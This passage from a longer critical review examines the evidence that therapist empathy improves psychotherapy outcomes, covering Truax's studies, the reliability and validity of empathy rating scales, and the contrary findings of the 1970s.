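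Truax and Carkhuff's argument for harm also depended on therapy having no effect on average, and the Wisconsin comparison was too small to establish that. With 16 patients on each side, the 95 per cent confidence interval around a difference in average change extends about 0.7 standard deviations in each direction. A real benefit of half a standard deviation, which is a respectable effect for a treatment, would have failed to reach significance roughly seven times in ten. Matching the patients would have improved the chance of detecting it somewhat. The direct comparison between the low group and the controls is therefore better evidence of harm than the reasoning from averages. However, patients were assigned to psychotherapy by coin toss but were not randomly assigned to more or less empathic therapists, and those who were hardest to understand may also have been the least likely to recover.

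Langer summarises the findings for empathy alone. Patients whose therapists scored highest on the Accurate Empathy Scale showed the largest fall in schizophrenic tendencies on the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a long questionnaire about symptoms and personality. Judges' empathy ratings also correlated positively with how fully patients experienced and expressed their feelings in the sessions, whereas therapists' ratings of their own empathy correlated negatively (−.47 early in therapy and −.37 at the end). As a group, the patients did not become more open to their feelings during therapy, although Rogers's theory treats this change as the route to improvement.

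In the summer of 1962, Gendlin and Kiesler complained to Rogers that Truax would not let them see the rating data he had prepared. Rogers waited for the university to make Truax hand over the papers he kept at home, and Truax then reported them stolen to the police. Gondra (2026), in *Philippa M. Coughlan y Marjorie H. Klein*, dates the crisis to 1964 instead. As a result of the crisis, Kiesler had to organise a new rating of the 1,204 hours of recordings. The 1967 results therefore rest on a second set of scores, and Truax's papers of 1961 and 1963 presumably rest on the first. The second set still supported the hypothesis, which counts in its favour because Kiesler and Gendlin had by then fallen out with Truax so badly that they wanted him removed as one of the book's main editors.

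In one of those early papers, Truax studied 14 patients with schizophrenia who had been in intensive therapy for between six months and four and a half years. Their therapists' average empathy correlated .77 with a composite measure of outcome and .48 with personality changes that judges who didn't know the cases inferred from the MMPI and the Rorschach inkblot test. Langer calls both results significant. But with 14 patients, a correlation has to reach about .53 to be significant on the usual two-tailed test, so the .48 is significant only if the researcher decides in advance to look for a positive correlation alone. The confidence interval around the .77 runs from about .40 to .92, even if every patient counts as an independent case.

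Ferdinand van der Veen's study of 15 hospital patients was equally small but had ten therapists, so one or two unusual people are less likely to have produced the result. He combined changes on six psychological tests and the percentage of time spent in hospital into one outcome score. Empathy was strongly related to this score, both on average and at four of the five points where he sampled the therapy. On average, the relation between genuineness and outcome fell just short of significance, and the relation for warmth fell further short.

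### Four psychiatrists at Johns Hopkins

None of these studies randomly assigned patients to more and less empathic therapists. The closest evidence came from recordings made at the Henry Phipps Psychiatric Clinic of Johns Hopkins Hospital, which researchers had originally collected to test whether an interview explaining therapy would help patients benefit from it. Mitchell (1971) gives the fullest account in *Relationship Between Therapist Response to Therapist-Relevant Client Expressions and Therapy Process*. The researchers screened 58 people and excluded 12, mostly because they had been in therapy before or knew too much about it. Six more dropped out before the third session. The remaining 40 were outpatients with neurotic problems, aged 18 to 55.

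Four resident psychiatrists treated the patients, three in their second year and one in the fourth. All leaned towards psychoanalysis, and none knew what the study was about. Before therapy began, a research psychiatrist had judged each patient an attractive or unattractive prospect, on grounds such as education, warmth and ease with other people. Each resident received six attractive patients and four unattractive ones, chosen at random within those limits, and half of each resident's patients had received the preparatory interview. Treatment lasted four months and averaged 12.7 sessions. This design makes it unlikely that the more empathic residents had easier patients.

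Truax and his colleagues took six three-minute excerpts from each patient's recordings, two each from the first session, the tenth, and the fifth before the last. Four undergraduates rated the excerpts for empathy. Their average rating had a reliability of .63, which implies only about .30 for a single rater by the Spearman-Brown formula. Two of the residents scored high on empathy and genuineness, and two scored low. Truax reported that 90 per cent of patients (18 of 20) improved with therapists who offered high levels of the therapeutic conditions, compared with 50 per cent (10 of 20) with therapists who offered lower levels.

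Many of the planned excerpts were missing because tapes were inaudible or patients had stopped coming. In Mitchell's analysis of the same recordings, excerpts from the tenth session were available for 13 patients of the high-scoring residents but only seven patients of the low-scoring ones. At the third sampling point, the numbers were ten and three. The low-scoring residents' averages therefore depended more on first sessions. If therapists come to understand their patients better over time, residents whose patients left early would have scored lower for that reason alone.

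The 90 and 50 per cent improvement rates probably come from the residents' ratings of their own success. The study had five outcome measures, but the rates cover all the patients, including six who did not return for the final evaluation and were rated only by their therapists. Four of the six belonged to low-scoring residents, who had rated them unchanged or worse. The other two belonged to a high-scoring resident, who had rated them improved. Without these six, the difference would shrink to 16 of 18 patients improved for the high-scoring residents against 10 of 16 for the low-scoring ones.

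Truax and Wittmer (1970), in *The Effect of the Therapist's Degree of Focus on Defense Mechanisms*, later analysed all five measures separately. They used the F ratio, which compares the variation between groups with the variation among patients within them. Chance alone would produce an F of about 1, and here F had to exceed about 4.1 to be significant. The last column of the table gives each F as a correlation, calculated as r = √(F / (F + error degrees of freedom)), with 36 error degrees of freedom for the first measure and 30 for the others. F has no sign, so r shows the size of an association but not its direction.

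| Outcome measure | Who judged | Patients | F for empathy | Equivalent r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall improvement | Therapist | 40 | 6.37 (significant) | .39 |
| Overall improvement | Patient | 34 | 6.03 (significant) | .41 |
| Improvement in the three symptoms the patient most wanted to change | Patient | 34 | 1.00 | .18 |
| Change on a checklist of 50 symptoms, completed before and after therapy | Patient | 34 | 1.04 | .18 |
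| Ineffectiveness in dealings with other people | Research interviewer | 34 | 0.78 | .16 |

Empathy made a significant difference on the two measures in which the patient or therapist gave an overall rating of the outcome. It made no significant difference on the only measure that compared symptoms before and after therapy, or on the only one judged by an outsider. With 34 patients, the nonsignificant results cannot rule out a modest benefit. But the overall pattern fits another explanation equally well, that patients and therapists who got on well both felt the therapy had worked. The delinquency-prevention study that Truax and Carkhuff cited at the start of their book had shown that such feelings can differ greatly from actual results.

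Mitchell's own analysis supports the same conclusion. The best predictor of a therapist's verdict was how difficult the therapist had found it to establish a good relationship with the patient (r = −.70). Once Mitchell had allowed for this difficulty, the core conditions did not significantly improve the prediction. They did help to predict the patients' own verdicts, with a partial correlation of .46, but did not significantly predict change on the symptom checklist.

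Warmth, taken on its own, was associated with less improvement. Truax explained that warmth was negatively correlated with empathy and genuineness in this sample, and argued that when one condition does not vary with the other two, researchers should predict outcome from the two that are correlated. Across the 40 patients, however, warmth was almost uncorrelated with empathy (.07) and genuineness (−.11). The rule also makes the hypothesis difficult to refute, because any one of the three conditions can fail. In a study of 40 chronic patients in group therapy, genuineness was associated with less improvement, and in another of 80 outpatients, empathy had the weakest relation to improvement. The rule also departs from Rogers's hypothesis, which required all three conditions.

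### Six ways to divide four therapists

The most serious problem with the Johns Hopkins result is that it compares two therapists with two others. A split as uneven as 18 against 10 would arise by chance only about 1.4 per cent of the time if the 40 patients were independent cases, but they were not, because only four therapists treated them.

If the four residents are labelled A to D, from best to worst patient outcomes, the raters could have placed any of six pairs in the high-empathy group: A and B, A and C, A and D, B and C, B and D, or C and D. If empathy scores had nothing to do with improvement, each pair would be equally likely, so the result most favourable to the theory, in which A and B score high, would occur one time in six, or 17 per cent of the time. A comparison between two pairs of therapists therefore cannot reach the conventional 5 per cent significance level, however many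 patients they treat.

With a few more therapists, a perfect result would have been much less likely to arise by chance. Six therapists can be divided into two groups of three in 20 ways, so the chance probability would be 5 per cent. Eight can be divided into two groups of four in 70 ways, which lowers it to 1.4 per cent. Using the full order of the scores instead of a high and a low pair also helps. Four therapists can be ranked in 24 ways, so a perfect match between the rankings for empathy and success would have a one-in-24 probability by chance, provided that the researchers had predicted its direction.

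Random assignment gives good reason to think that any lasting difference in results between the residents was due to the residents, but it does not show which of their qualities was responsible. Truax and Wittmer's paper illustrates this, because it also reports how much the residents focused on patients' defence mechanisms, the habits by which people avoid painful thoughts. Rogers's school avoided confronting patients with these. Yet a strong focus on them was associated with significantly more improvement on two of the five measures (the therapist's overall verdict and the patient's three chosen symptoms), and empathy was associated with significantly more improvement on no more than two.

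Truax and Wittmer sorted the patients into four cells, by high or low empathy and high or low focus on defences. Each cell held ten patients, and each resident had treated ten, so each cell apparently contained one resident's patients. If so, the effects of empathy, focus and their interaction account for all three independent comparisons that four residents allow, and the analysis could not separate these effects from other differences between the residents. For example, if the resident who scored high on both was also the one in the fourth year of training, any benefit of experience would appear as an effect of empathy and focus.

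A one-in-six result can still add to the evidence from a series of studies. If three independent studies, each with four new therapists, all produced the most favourable arrangement, the probability of that happening by chance alone would be one in 216. Truax presented the Johns Hopkins study as a check on earlier findings in a new setting, so the case for his claim depended on whether the other studies were sound and independent enough to strengthen its result.

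### Secretaries as counsellors

Truax and Lister made an important improvement on the Johns Hopkins study by having people outside the therapy judge the outcome. They worked in a residential centre for vocational rehabilitation, whose clients had spinal injuries, orthopaedic and hearing problems, intellectual disabilities or disturbed behaviour. They randomly assigned 168 clients to 24 therapy groups of seven, which met weekly during a six-month period. Four of the eight group leaders were experienced counsellors with master's degrees. The other four were aides whom the centre had recruited from applicants for secretarial jobs and given no special training.

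Undergraduates rated two three-minute excerpts from each session, and Truax and Lister used these scores to divide the groups into the 12 highest and 12 lowest on empathy. They did the same for warmth. Every month, the supervisors who taught the clients their trades rated them on eight five-point scales, without knowing the group leaders' scores. In the table, the high groups' average comes first in each pair, and an asterisk marks a significant difference.

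| Supervisors' rating | High and low empathy | High and low warmth |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity of work | 4.54, 3.82* | 4.41, 3.93* |
| Quality of work | 4.18, 3.76* | 4.17, 3.77* |
| Ability to learn | 3.92, 3.62* | 4.04, 3.50* |
| Overall progress | 3.82, 3.38* | 3.79, 3.41* |
| Dependability | 3.99, 3.61 | 3.87, 3.72 |
| Attitude to work | 3.90, 3.65 | 3.83, 3.72 |
| Progress in the past month | 3.75, 3.53 | 3.69, 3.59 |
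| Cooperativeness | 4.34, 4.60 | 4.44, 4.50 |

Fourteen of the 16 differences favoured the high groups and eight were significant, when about one would be expected by chance. A supervisor's opinion that a client had done more and better work is also harder to explain away than a patient's feeling of having been helped. But the 16 comparisons are not independent and may reflect a single finding. A supervisor who thinks well of a client will tend to rate that client higher on most of the scales. The same four scales were also significant for both conditions, which would happen if largely the same groups scored high on empathy and warmth.

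One of the four is also odd. Six months of group therapy might well make people work harder, but it is less obvious why it should raise their ability to learn. Clients with an understanding group leader may have become less anxious and so learned faster, or some groups may have happened to contain quicker and more talkative people, who were easier to be empathic with. Eight people led the 24 groups, an average of three each. If each leader's groups all fell on the same side of the dividing line, the study compared four leaders with four others, which is better than two against two but far from 168 independent cases.

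In an earlier comparison at the centre, Truax and Lister gave aides and professional counsellors sole charge of their own clients, and the aides' clients made more progress. Truax and Lister saw this as a challenge to long professional training, and it does suggest that a degree in counselling is not what helps clients. It is less clear that the result supports the claim about empathy. In the group study, the counsellors did not score demonstrably higher than the aides on empathy or warmth, which fits the idea that their training had not taught these qualities. But if aides and counsellors were about equally empathic, empathy cannot explain why the aides' clients made more progress.

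### Adding up the evidence

The foreword to *Toward Effective Counseling and Psychotherapy* described a profession with "unabating enthusiasm for forms of treatment whose effectiveness could not be objectively demonstrated". Truax and Carkhuff's studies had used dozens of outcome measures, from personality tests to days out of hospital, and none was obviously the right one. To provide objective evidence, they counted how many results favoured high conditions and how many did not, and argued that the favourable share was too large to be due to chance.

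Langer reproduced their table for the Accurate Empathy Scale. It lists about ten studies, with between eight and 160 clients each, in hospitals, outpatient clinics and institutions for young offenders. In most studies, the overall measure of outcome significantly favoured clients who had received more empathy, and it never significantly favoured those who had received less. If empathy scores were unrelated to outcome, fewer than one study in twenty should significantly favour the clients who received more empathy, so luck alone is not a plausible explanation for these results.

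Several studies in the series also used outcomes that depended little on anyone's opinion. Among 160 hospital patients in group therapy, those offered high levels of the three conditions spent more of the following year out of hospital. Another study compared forty treated girls in an institution for delinquents with an untreated group. The girls offered high levels of the conditions afterwards spent more time at liberty than those offered low levels or those left untreated. Underachieving college students improved their grades more if their group counsellors offered high levels of the conditions than if they received moderate levels or no counselling.

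In the study of 80 outpatients in groups, those offered high conditions showed above-average improvement on 21 of 23 measures, and those offered low conditions showed the reverse. The second result adds nothing to the first, because when people are divided into two halves and one half is above the average, the other must be below it. The 23 measures are also related. Anxiety, low mood and poor self-esteem tend to improve together, so a single chance difference between the groups could show up on most of the measures at once. This makes the result more likely to occur by chance than 21 or more heads in 23 coin tosses, which would happen about three times in 100,000. Counting results for the conditions together can also overstate the evidence for each one, since empathy had the weakest relation to improvement in this study.

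The studies also overlapped. Truax used the same 14 hospital patients in more than one analysis, and he was an author of almost every study in the table. Because the studies shared methods, they could also share errors. If his raters tended to give high scores to calm, fluent therapists, or if patients who were already recovering made their therapists sound more understanding, every study in the table would be biased in the same direction, and their agreement would not make the claim more convincing.

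The table is limited to Truax's scale, so it leaves out researchers who measured empathy in other ways and had less success in linking it to outcome. Langer describes three such studies, in print or available by 1963, none of which found a relation with outcome. Lesser used a questionnaire for clients and therapists, and also tested how well the therapists could predict their clients' self-descriptions. Katz tried both prediction and judges' ratings with 21 school students. Gonyea asked supervisors to describe the relationships that eight trainee counsellors formed with 208 clients. A fourth study, by Cartwright and Lerner, had mixed results for 28 clients and 16 therapists. Therapists who accurately predicted their clients' self-descriptions at the end of therapy had clients who improved more, but accuracy near the beginning was not significantly related to improvement.

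It was reasonable in 1967 to conclude that Truax's empathy scores went with better outcomes more often than expected by chance, across an unusually wide range of clients. This was an achievement in a field where few people had recorded their sessions, let alone had strangers rate them. But the evidence did not show how strong the association was, because a count of significant results ignores their size, or whether it would hold for therapists Truax had not studied. It also did not show that empathy caused the improvement, since no one had randomly assigned clients to receive more or less empathy from otherwise similar therapists. Eckert reports that reviewers began to raise such objections in the early 1970s, as larger studies in Arkansas and at Temple University failed to find the expected relation between empathy and outcome.

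## Whether the ratings measure understanding or a manner of speaking

The outcome studies assumed that a therapist who scored high on the Accurate Empathy Scale had understood the client accurately. In 1966 Truax published an experiment that casts doubt on this. Four raters scored 50 excerpts from the work of five therapists, both intact and with the client's words erased. Rennie, Burke and Toukmanian report in *Counsellor Communication Style as a Determinant of Rater-Perceived Empathy* that the two sets of scores correlated .68, about as high as the scale's reliability. Hearing the client apparently made little difference to the raters, although nobody can check whether a reply is accurate without knowing what the client said.

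### Correcting for unreliable ratings

A correlation of .68 looks well short of perfect, but random error puts a perfect correlation out of reach. The highest correlation to expect between two sets of scores is the square root of the product of their reliabilities. The four raters' combined reliability was .76 for the whole excerpts and .66 for the erased ones, which gives a ceiling of about .71. Dividing the observed correlation by this ceiling estimates what it would be without random error:

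.68 / √(.76 × .66) = .96

On this estimate, the raters ranked the excerpts in almost the same order whether or not they could hear the client.

The corrected correlation of .96 is imprecise and probably too high. If the 50 excerpts were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval around the uncorrected .68 would run from .50 to .81. After correction, it would run from .70 to more than 1, which is impossible for a real correlation. The excerpts came from only five therapists, so the uncertainty is greater still. The correction also assumes that the errors in one set of scores are unrelated to the errors in the other, but the same four people produced both. If one rater finds a therapist's voice cold and the other three do not, that reaction counts as error in the reliability figures. But the rater hears the same voice in both versions and marks it down both times, which raises the correlation.

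Rennie and colleagues found other weaknesses in the design. Because there were only five voices, raters could have carried their opinion of a therapist over from the whole excerpts to the erased ones. Some raters heard the erased versions first, which may have taught them to attend only to the therapist, and Truax did not check whether the order mattered. His editing also preserved the therapist's share of the time, so raters could still tell who had done most of the talking.

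### Opposite conclusions from similar evidence

In 1970 and 1972, Chinsky and Rappaport argued that Truax's raters must have been responding to something outside his definition of empathy, such as the therapist's style of communication. Truax replied to their first paper in *The meaning and reliability of accurate empathy ratings* (1972). According to Yeoman's 1984 University of Waikato thesis, *Empathic Understanding*, Truax maintained that raters could measure a therapist's sensitivity and ability to express it as reliably and validly without the client's statements as with them. Rappaport and Chinsky answered that the studies he cited as examples made it even more doubtful that the scale measured empathy in particular. Yeoman agreed with them, because Truax's own definition of stage 8 describes a therapist who voices feelings the client is scarcely aware of and changes course after a mistake.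 A rater could hardly recognise this without hearing the client.

Rogers used similar evidence to support the opposite conclusion. In 1975 he cited a 1953 study by Quinn, which had found that listeners could infer the degree of empathy fairly accurately from the therapist's responses alone. He took this as evidence that understanding comes from the therapist and that appealing clients do not draw it out. But his argument depends on the listeners having judged empathy, which Chinsky and Rappaport disputed. Removing the client's words also does not remove the client's effect on the therapist, who may sound warmer and more fluent when at ease with a likeable client.

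Chinsky and Rappaport's conclusion does not strictly follow either, because a counsellor's reply often reveals what the client said. If a counsellor says, "You've dreaded the exam results all week, and your father asking about them makes it worse," a listener can reconstruct much of what the client said and may reasonably think the counsellor has been paying attention. But if the client had actually complained that his father never asked about the exam, the whole excerpt would deserve a much lower score, while the version without the client's words would sound exactly the same. Truax's experiment could expose the difference only if his therapists made such mistakes often enough. A better test would combine each counsellor's replies with another client's words. Scores should then fall sharply if raters are judging accuracy, but hardly change if they are judging style.

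### The York replication

Rennie and colleagues repeated Truax's experiment at York University in Canada, using the Carkhuff scale and many more counsellors. Of the 64 counsellors, 44 were undergraduates on a counselling course, ten were graduate trainees and ten were students from an unrelated course. Nine paid undergraduates served as clients, each describing a difficulty with someone important in their life. The researchers split each seven-minute interview in half and used one half as the whole excerpt. To make the erased version, they re-recorded only the counsellor's remarks, with a standard gap of three to five seconds between them, so that raters could not tell how much of the time the counsellor had talked.

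For 32 of the counsellors, the whole and erased excerpts came from the same half of the interview, and their scores correlated .61. For the other 32, the erased excerpt came from the other half, so raters could not be influenced by remembering their scores for the same remarks. These scores correlated .51. The four raters' combined reliability was .65 for the whole excerpts and .69 for the erased ones, and correcting for this unreliability raises the correlations to .91 and .76. The lower figure may partly reflect real changes in empathy between the two halves of an interview. But with only 32 counsellors in each group, the difference between .61 and .51 could easily be due to chance.

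The researchers also tested what the raters might have been responding to. Assistants sorted the counsellors' remarks and tones of voice into categories, and the researchers correlated the frequency of each category with the empathy scores. One category, "open invitations to talk", included reflections of feeling as well as open questions.

| Feature of the counsellor's speech | Correlation with empathy, client audible | Correlation with empathy, client erased |
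|---|---|---|
| Open invitations to talk | .39 | .38 |
| Expressive voice (energetic and caring) | .32 | .34 |
| Usual voice | −.07 | −.21 |
| Closed questions | −.21 | −.26 |
| Interpretation and advice | −.24 | −.05 |
| Distorted voice (thin, low in energy or oddly pitched) | −.26 | −.08 |

The six features had a multiple correlation of .56 with the empathy scores in both versions, explaining 31 per cent of the variance. Six predictors will fit some of the chance variation among 64 people, and the usual adjustment for this reduces the figure to about 24 per cent. Only 65 per cent of the variance in the whole-excerpt scores was reliable, so the counts predicted more than a third of what the raters agreed on, without any information about what the client had said. The rest could reflect accuracy or other features of speech that nobody counted.

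A counsellor's style may also indicate how well they understand the client. Rennie and colleagues suggested that open invitations encourage clients to explore their own view, whereas advice makes them adapt to the counsellor's. A counsellor who gives advice after thirty seconds has probably not understood much, so a rater who marks them down for it will often be right about their understanding.

### Four raters who differ

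Two of the four raters in the York study were graduate students at the university, and the other two came from a human services organisation in Guelph. On a five-level scale, the Guelph pair averaged 1.67 and the York pair 2.35, a gap of nearly one standard deviation. The Guelph raters had trained on a revised version of the scale, which may explain some of the gap. Erasing the client's voice made no significant difference to the average, so the level of the scores depended far more on which group the raters came from than on whether they could hear the client.

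The raters also differed about individual counsellors. The reliability for a pair of raters, which estimates how dependable one rater's scores are, averaged only .32 for the whole excerpts. The average of all four raters had a reliability of .65, as the Spearman-Brown formula predicts. In one rater's scores, 32 per cent of the variance is common to the raters and 68 per cent is error. Averaging four raters leaves the common part at 32 but divides the error by four, to 17, because independent errors partly cancel out. The reliability is then 32 / (32 + 17), or .65. A researcher would need nine such raters to reach .80.

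Adding raters would not remove a bias they all shared, such as a liking for energetic voices. Rennie and colleagues also warned that pairs of raters in other studies usually agreed more closely than theirs did, so the results might not apply to raters with more consistent standards.

### What else raters may be hearing

Yeoman collected several other explanations of what raters respond to on the Accurate Empathy Scale. In the 1967 book on the Wisconsin project, Kiesler, Mathieu and Klein suggested that raters might be responding to the therapist's evident commitment to the client. Wenegrat used factor analysis, which groups measures that vary together, and concluded that they were responding to general assertiveness. Caracena and Vicory found that observers gave higher scores to interviewers who gave longer replies and did more of the talking, but verbosity did not seem to matter much to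 the interviewees.

Yeoman also asked two supervisors to rank counsellors on expertise, ten months after they had judged the same counsellors' empathy. The expertise and empathy rankings correlated .58 for one supervisor and .75 for the other. Expert counsellors may be more empathic, but the supervisors may also have based both rankings on one general opinion of each counsellor.

Some evidence suggests that raters listen to the client. Avery, D'Augelli and Danish, in *An Empirical Investigation of the Construct Validity of Empathic Understanding Ratings*, varied how much of an exchange experienced raters heard, from the client's statement to the client's response to the therapist. The raters' judgements of empathy changed significantly with the amount they heard. But the scores may have risen or fallen together and kept much the same order, which would be compatible with the high correlations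 between ratings of whole excerpts and ratings of excerpts with the client's words erased.

In *Attunement as the Core of Therapist-Expressed Empathy*, Macaulay, Toukmanian and Gordon (2007) later studied sessions with 20 clients who had mild to moderate depression. They compared rated empathy with three qualities of the therapist's replies: attunement, tentativeness and exploration of meaning. As their title indicates, they considered attunement central. That view fits Truax's definition better than the York results do, but raters also judge attunement, and may do so partly by a counsellor's tone.

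### Whether different instruments agree

If two instruments measure the same kind of empathy, their scores should correlate about as highly as their reliabilities allow. Kurtz and Grummon compared six measures on 31 clients and their counsellors: a standard test of sensitivity to feelings, two tests of how well the counsellor predicted the client's self-description, observers' ratings on the Carkhuff scale, and the Relationship Inventory filled in separately by client and counsellor. No two measures correlated significantly, though observers' and clients' ratings came close. With 31 pairs, a correlation must reach about .36 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a modest association.

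Langer, who studied mostly the same clients, noticed that observers' and clients' ratings usually differ in the instrument as well as the rater, so a low correlation between them could be due to either. To separate these effects, he had an observer fill in the clients' questionnaire from tapes. Yeoman made similar comparisons with 24 pairs of counsellors and clients, who met for up to three sessions. Four observers scored video excerpts on a nine-point scale that combined Truax's and Carkhuff's. The counsellors scored excerpts of their own sessions on the same scale, and both counsellors and clients completed the Relationship Inventory after each session. The table gives Yeoman's results for sessions one, two and three, in that order.

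| What differed | Langer | Yeoman |
|---|---|---|
| The person only | Observer and client, both on the questionnaire: .46 and .42 | Observers and counsellors, both on the scale: .61, .39, .70. Clients and counsellors, both on the questionnaire: −.19, −.15, .13 |
| The instrument only | Observers on the scale and on the questionnaire: .11 | Counsellors on the scale and on the questionnaire: −.16, −.22, −.16 |
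| Both | Observer on the scale and client on the questionnaire: −.04 and −.13 | Observers on the scale and clients on the questionnaire: .38, .00, −.22 |

The most troubling results are those in which only the instrument changed. In Yeoman's study, counsellors who scored themselves high on the observers' scale did not tend to do so on the questionnaire. Unreliable ratings are not enough to explain the similar result in Langer's study, since correcting his correlation of .11 for the low reliabilities of the two instruments (.51 and .63) raises it only to .19. However, his 24 clients are too few to establish that the true correlation is close to zero, because the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −.31 to .49. Yeoman's counsellors also rated their excerpts six to nine weeks after filling in the questionnaire, and the excerpts covered only part of each session.

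Truax and Carkhuff argued that clients and observers disagreed because disturbed people often misjudge their therapists. Caracena and Vicory tested this explanation by using ordinary college students as clients, and still found little relation between the students' ratings and the observers'. On Truax and Carkhuff's account, the hospital patients in the Wisconsin project should have been among the worst judges, but they agreed with observers unusually well. Langer gives the correlations as .71 early in therapy and .38 at the end.

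Elliott and colleagues do not find the weak correlations surprising, because the instruments are supposed to measure different things. This defence is reasonable when an observer's rating of expressed empathy disagrees with a client's report of received empathy, but less convincing when the same counsellors judge themselves on two instruments or two observers hear the same interviews. If the instruments do measure different things, evidence about one is not evidence about another, so a finding that clients' questionnaires predict improvement does not validate the scores that observers give to transcripts.

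### Tests of accuracy

Tests of empathic accuracy are an imperfect check on the other measures, even though they compare the therapist's judgements with the client's own answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Study of Cognitive Empathy and Empathic Accuracy* explains why early tests of this kind fell out of favour. In a test that Rosalind Dymond published in 1949, pairs of people rated themselves and each other on six traits, such as self-confidence, and then predicted each other's answers. Lee Cronbach objected in 1955 that people could score well without understanding the other person as an individual. They might know how people of that kind usually describe themselves. A therapist could correctly predict that an anxious client will report worrying a lot, for example, because most anxious clients do. Both members of a pair might also prefer the middle of the scale, which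 would make their answers match.

William Ickes later developed a method that depends less on such general knowledge. He filmed two people talking in an ordinary setting, such as a waiting room. Each then watched the film and wrote down what they had been thinking and feeling, and what they believed the other had. Independent judges scored how closely the guesses matched the reports. Accuracy was usually only about 25 to 35 per cent, and people were poor judges of their own ability. Raters using Truax's scale have a similar task, because they must decide what a stranger feels but has not said. If they are about as accurate as Ickes's participants, they expect therapists to recognise many feelings that the client did not have.

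### Overlap with warmth and genuineness

Empathy is hard to separate from the other core conditions even when clients do the rating. Elliott and colleagues cite a 1977 review by Alan Gurman of more than 20 studies, most of which used the Relationship Inventory. On average, clients' ratings of empathy correlated .62 with their ratings of the therapist's genuineness and .53 with their ratings of positive regard, the inventory's nearest equivalent to warmth. The correlation with unconditionality, meaning how far the therapist's regard stayed the same whatever the client said or did, was only .28. If the empathy and genuineness scales each have a reliability of about .86, correcting for unreliability raises the correlation between them to .72, so they share roughly half of their reliable variance.

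The overlap was even greater in Barrett-Lennard's original data. Yeoman notes that empathy and genuineness correlated about as highly as two halves of the same scale did, so the scores barely distinguished them. Barrett-Lennard saw this as consistent with the theory, because a therapist has to be genuine to communicate empathy. But the same correlation would appear if clients who liked their therapist agreed with every favourable statement and rejected every unfavourable one.

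In Gurman's review, factor analyses of the scale scores typically produced one general factor that included empathy, genuineness and positive regard. Analyses of individual questions sometimes found a separate empathy factor, so clients can to some extent distinguish being understood from being liked. Elliott and colleagues regard empathy as a distinct part of a broader relationship quality. Observers' ratings of these qualities don't always overlap either. In the Johns Hopkins recordings, warmth and empathy were almost uncorrelated.

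### What a score can be taken to mean

An observer's score on Truax's or Carkhuff's scale measures how empathic a counsellor sounds to trained listeners. At York, this meant inviting the client to say more, sounding energetic and caring, and asking few closed questions. The score probably partly reflects accuracy too, since a counsellor who has understood nothing will struggle to sound convincing for long. But it cannot separate understanding from manner, and the erased-client experiments suggest that manner accounts for much of the score.

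A client's score on the Relationship Inventory reflects how well understood the client felt, as well as how genuine and accepting the therapist seemed. It is the more direct measure of received empathy, but a client can feel understood by a therapist who has misunderstood them, and may not discover the mistake until later.

Empathy scores could predict improvement even if they don't measure understanding, because a caring manner or a feeling of being understood may itself help people. So a correlation between observers' scores and outcome would not show that clients improve because their counsellors understand them accurately. A training course that raises counsellors' scores may only have taught them to sound more understanding.

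## Later tests and the pooled size of the association

In 1973 Mitchell, Bozarth, Truax and Krauft reported on the Arkansas project, the first large study to contradict Truax's earlier findings. It covered therapists across the United States. According to Eckert, only a small percentage of them practised client-centred therapy. The others included behaviour therapists, who try to change habits directly, and psychodynamic therapists, who look for the unconscious conflicts behind a problem. Neither empathy nor warmth was significantly related to outcome. Genuineness was, but the relation was weak.

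Two years later Sloane, Staples and colleagues published a study from Temple University. They mainly compared psychodynamic therapy with behaviour therapy, but also examined how the core conditions related to outcome within each. They found no significant relation in either, even for genuineness.

Much of the favourable research of the 1960s had come from Rogers's supporters and concerned client-centred therapy. But Rogers had made his claim about every kind of therapy, so it was fair to test it on therapists from other schools. The reviewers Parloff, Waskow and Wolfe considered the Arkansas project the best single test of this wider claim.

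### Scores that vary too little

In their 1978 review, Lambert, DeJulio and Stein pointed out that empathy scores were generally low in the Arkansas project and generally high among the psychodynamic therapists at Temple. If the therapists within each study varied little in empathy, a real relation between empathy and outcome could have gone undetected, a problem statisticians call restriction of range.

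The correlation between empathy and outcome is smaller in a group of therapists who differ less in empathy, even if each extra point of empathy goes with the same improvement. Suppose that the correlation is .28 among therapists in general, and that outcomes have a variance of 100. Empathy then accounts for 7.84 of the variance (.28 squared, times 100), and everything else accounts for 92.16. In a group whose empathy scores spread half as widely, empathy accounts for only a quarter as much, or 1.96, because variance depends on the square of the spread. The other influences still account for 92.16, so the total is 94.12. Empathy's share is now 2.1 per cent, and the correlation is the square root of .021, or about .14, which is about half its original size.

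The general formula is:

restricted r = kr / √(1 − r² + k²r²)

Here k is the standard deviation of the scores in the narrower group divided by the standard deviation in the wider one. With r = .28 and k = .5, the result is .14 / .97, or .14. A researcher needs about 100 clients to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of .28, and about 375 to have the same chance of detecting one of .14.

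This defence applies only to the psychodynamic half of the Temple study and does not explain why empathy was also unrelated to outcome in behaviour therapy. A low average also does not prove that the scores were close together, although they usually are when the average is near the bottom of the scale.

The Arkansas scores create another difficulty for Truax and Carkhuff. Elliott and colleagues note that most of the therapists scored below the minimum that researchers considered effective, and that outcomes were modest to moderate. Truax and Carkhuff had predicted that clients of such therapists would stay the same or get worse. If the scores were valid, these therapists were apparently doing some good. The low scores may therefore help defend the correlation between empathy and outcome, but they are evidence against the claim that therapists with low empathy do harm.

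A narrow range of scores may also be normal among therapists. In Langer's study, 22 of the 24 therapists at a university counselling centre scored below Carkhuff's minimum. If most working therapists score within a narrow band, the lower correlation applies to a client choosing between them, and the higher one applies only where both very good and very poor therapists are available.

Lambert and colleagues also objected that the rating scales were designed for client-centred therapy. A behaviour therapist may show an excellent understanding of a frightened client by choosing the right first exercise, but that choice would add little to the therapist's score on Truax's scale. The objection is reasonable, but it also weakens the Johns Hopkins result, since the four psychiatrists in that study leaned towards psychoanalysis.

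### The verdict of the 1970s and Patterson's reply

Eckert summarises several major reviews of psychotherapy research from 1977 and 1978, most of which concluded that later evidence did not support Truax's optimism. The reviewers generally agreed that the core conditions were important in most therapy, but not that they were always necessary. They did not consider the conditions sufficient either, except perhaps in client-centred therapy, where they make up most of the technique. Many saw the conditions as "nonspecific factors", present to some extent in most therapeutic relationships and helpful only in combination with particular techniques. Parloff, Waskow and Wolfe recommended that researchers stop studying the conditions in isolation and examine how they interact with the rest of therapy.

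Research on the subject declined. The *Annual Review of Psychology* gave the core conditions one paragraph in its 1978 chapter on individual psychotherapy and did not mention them in its 1981 and 1986 chapters.

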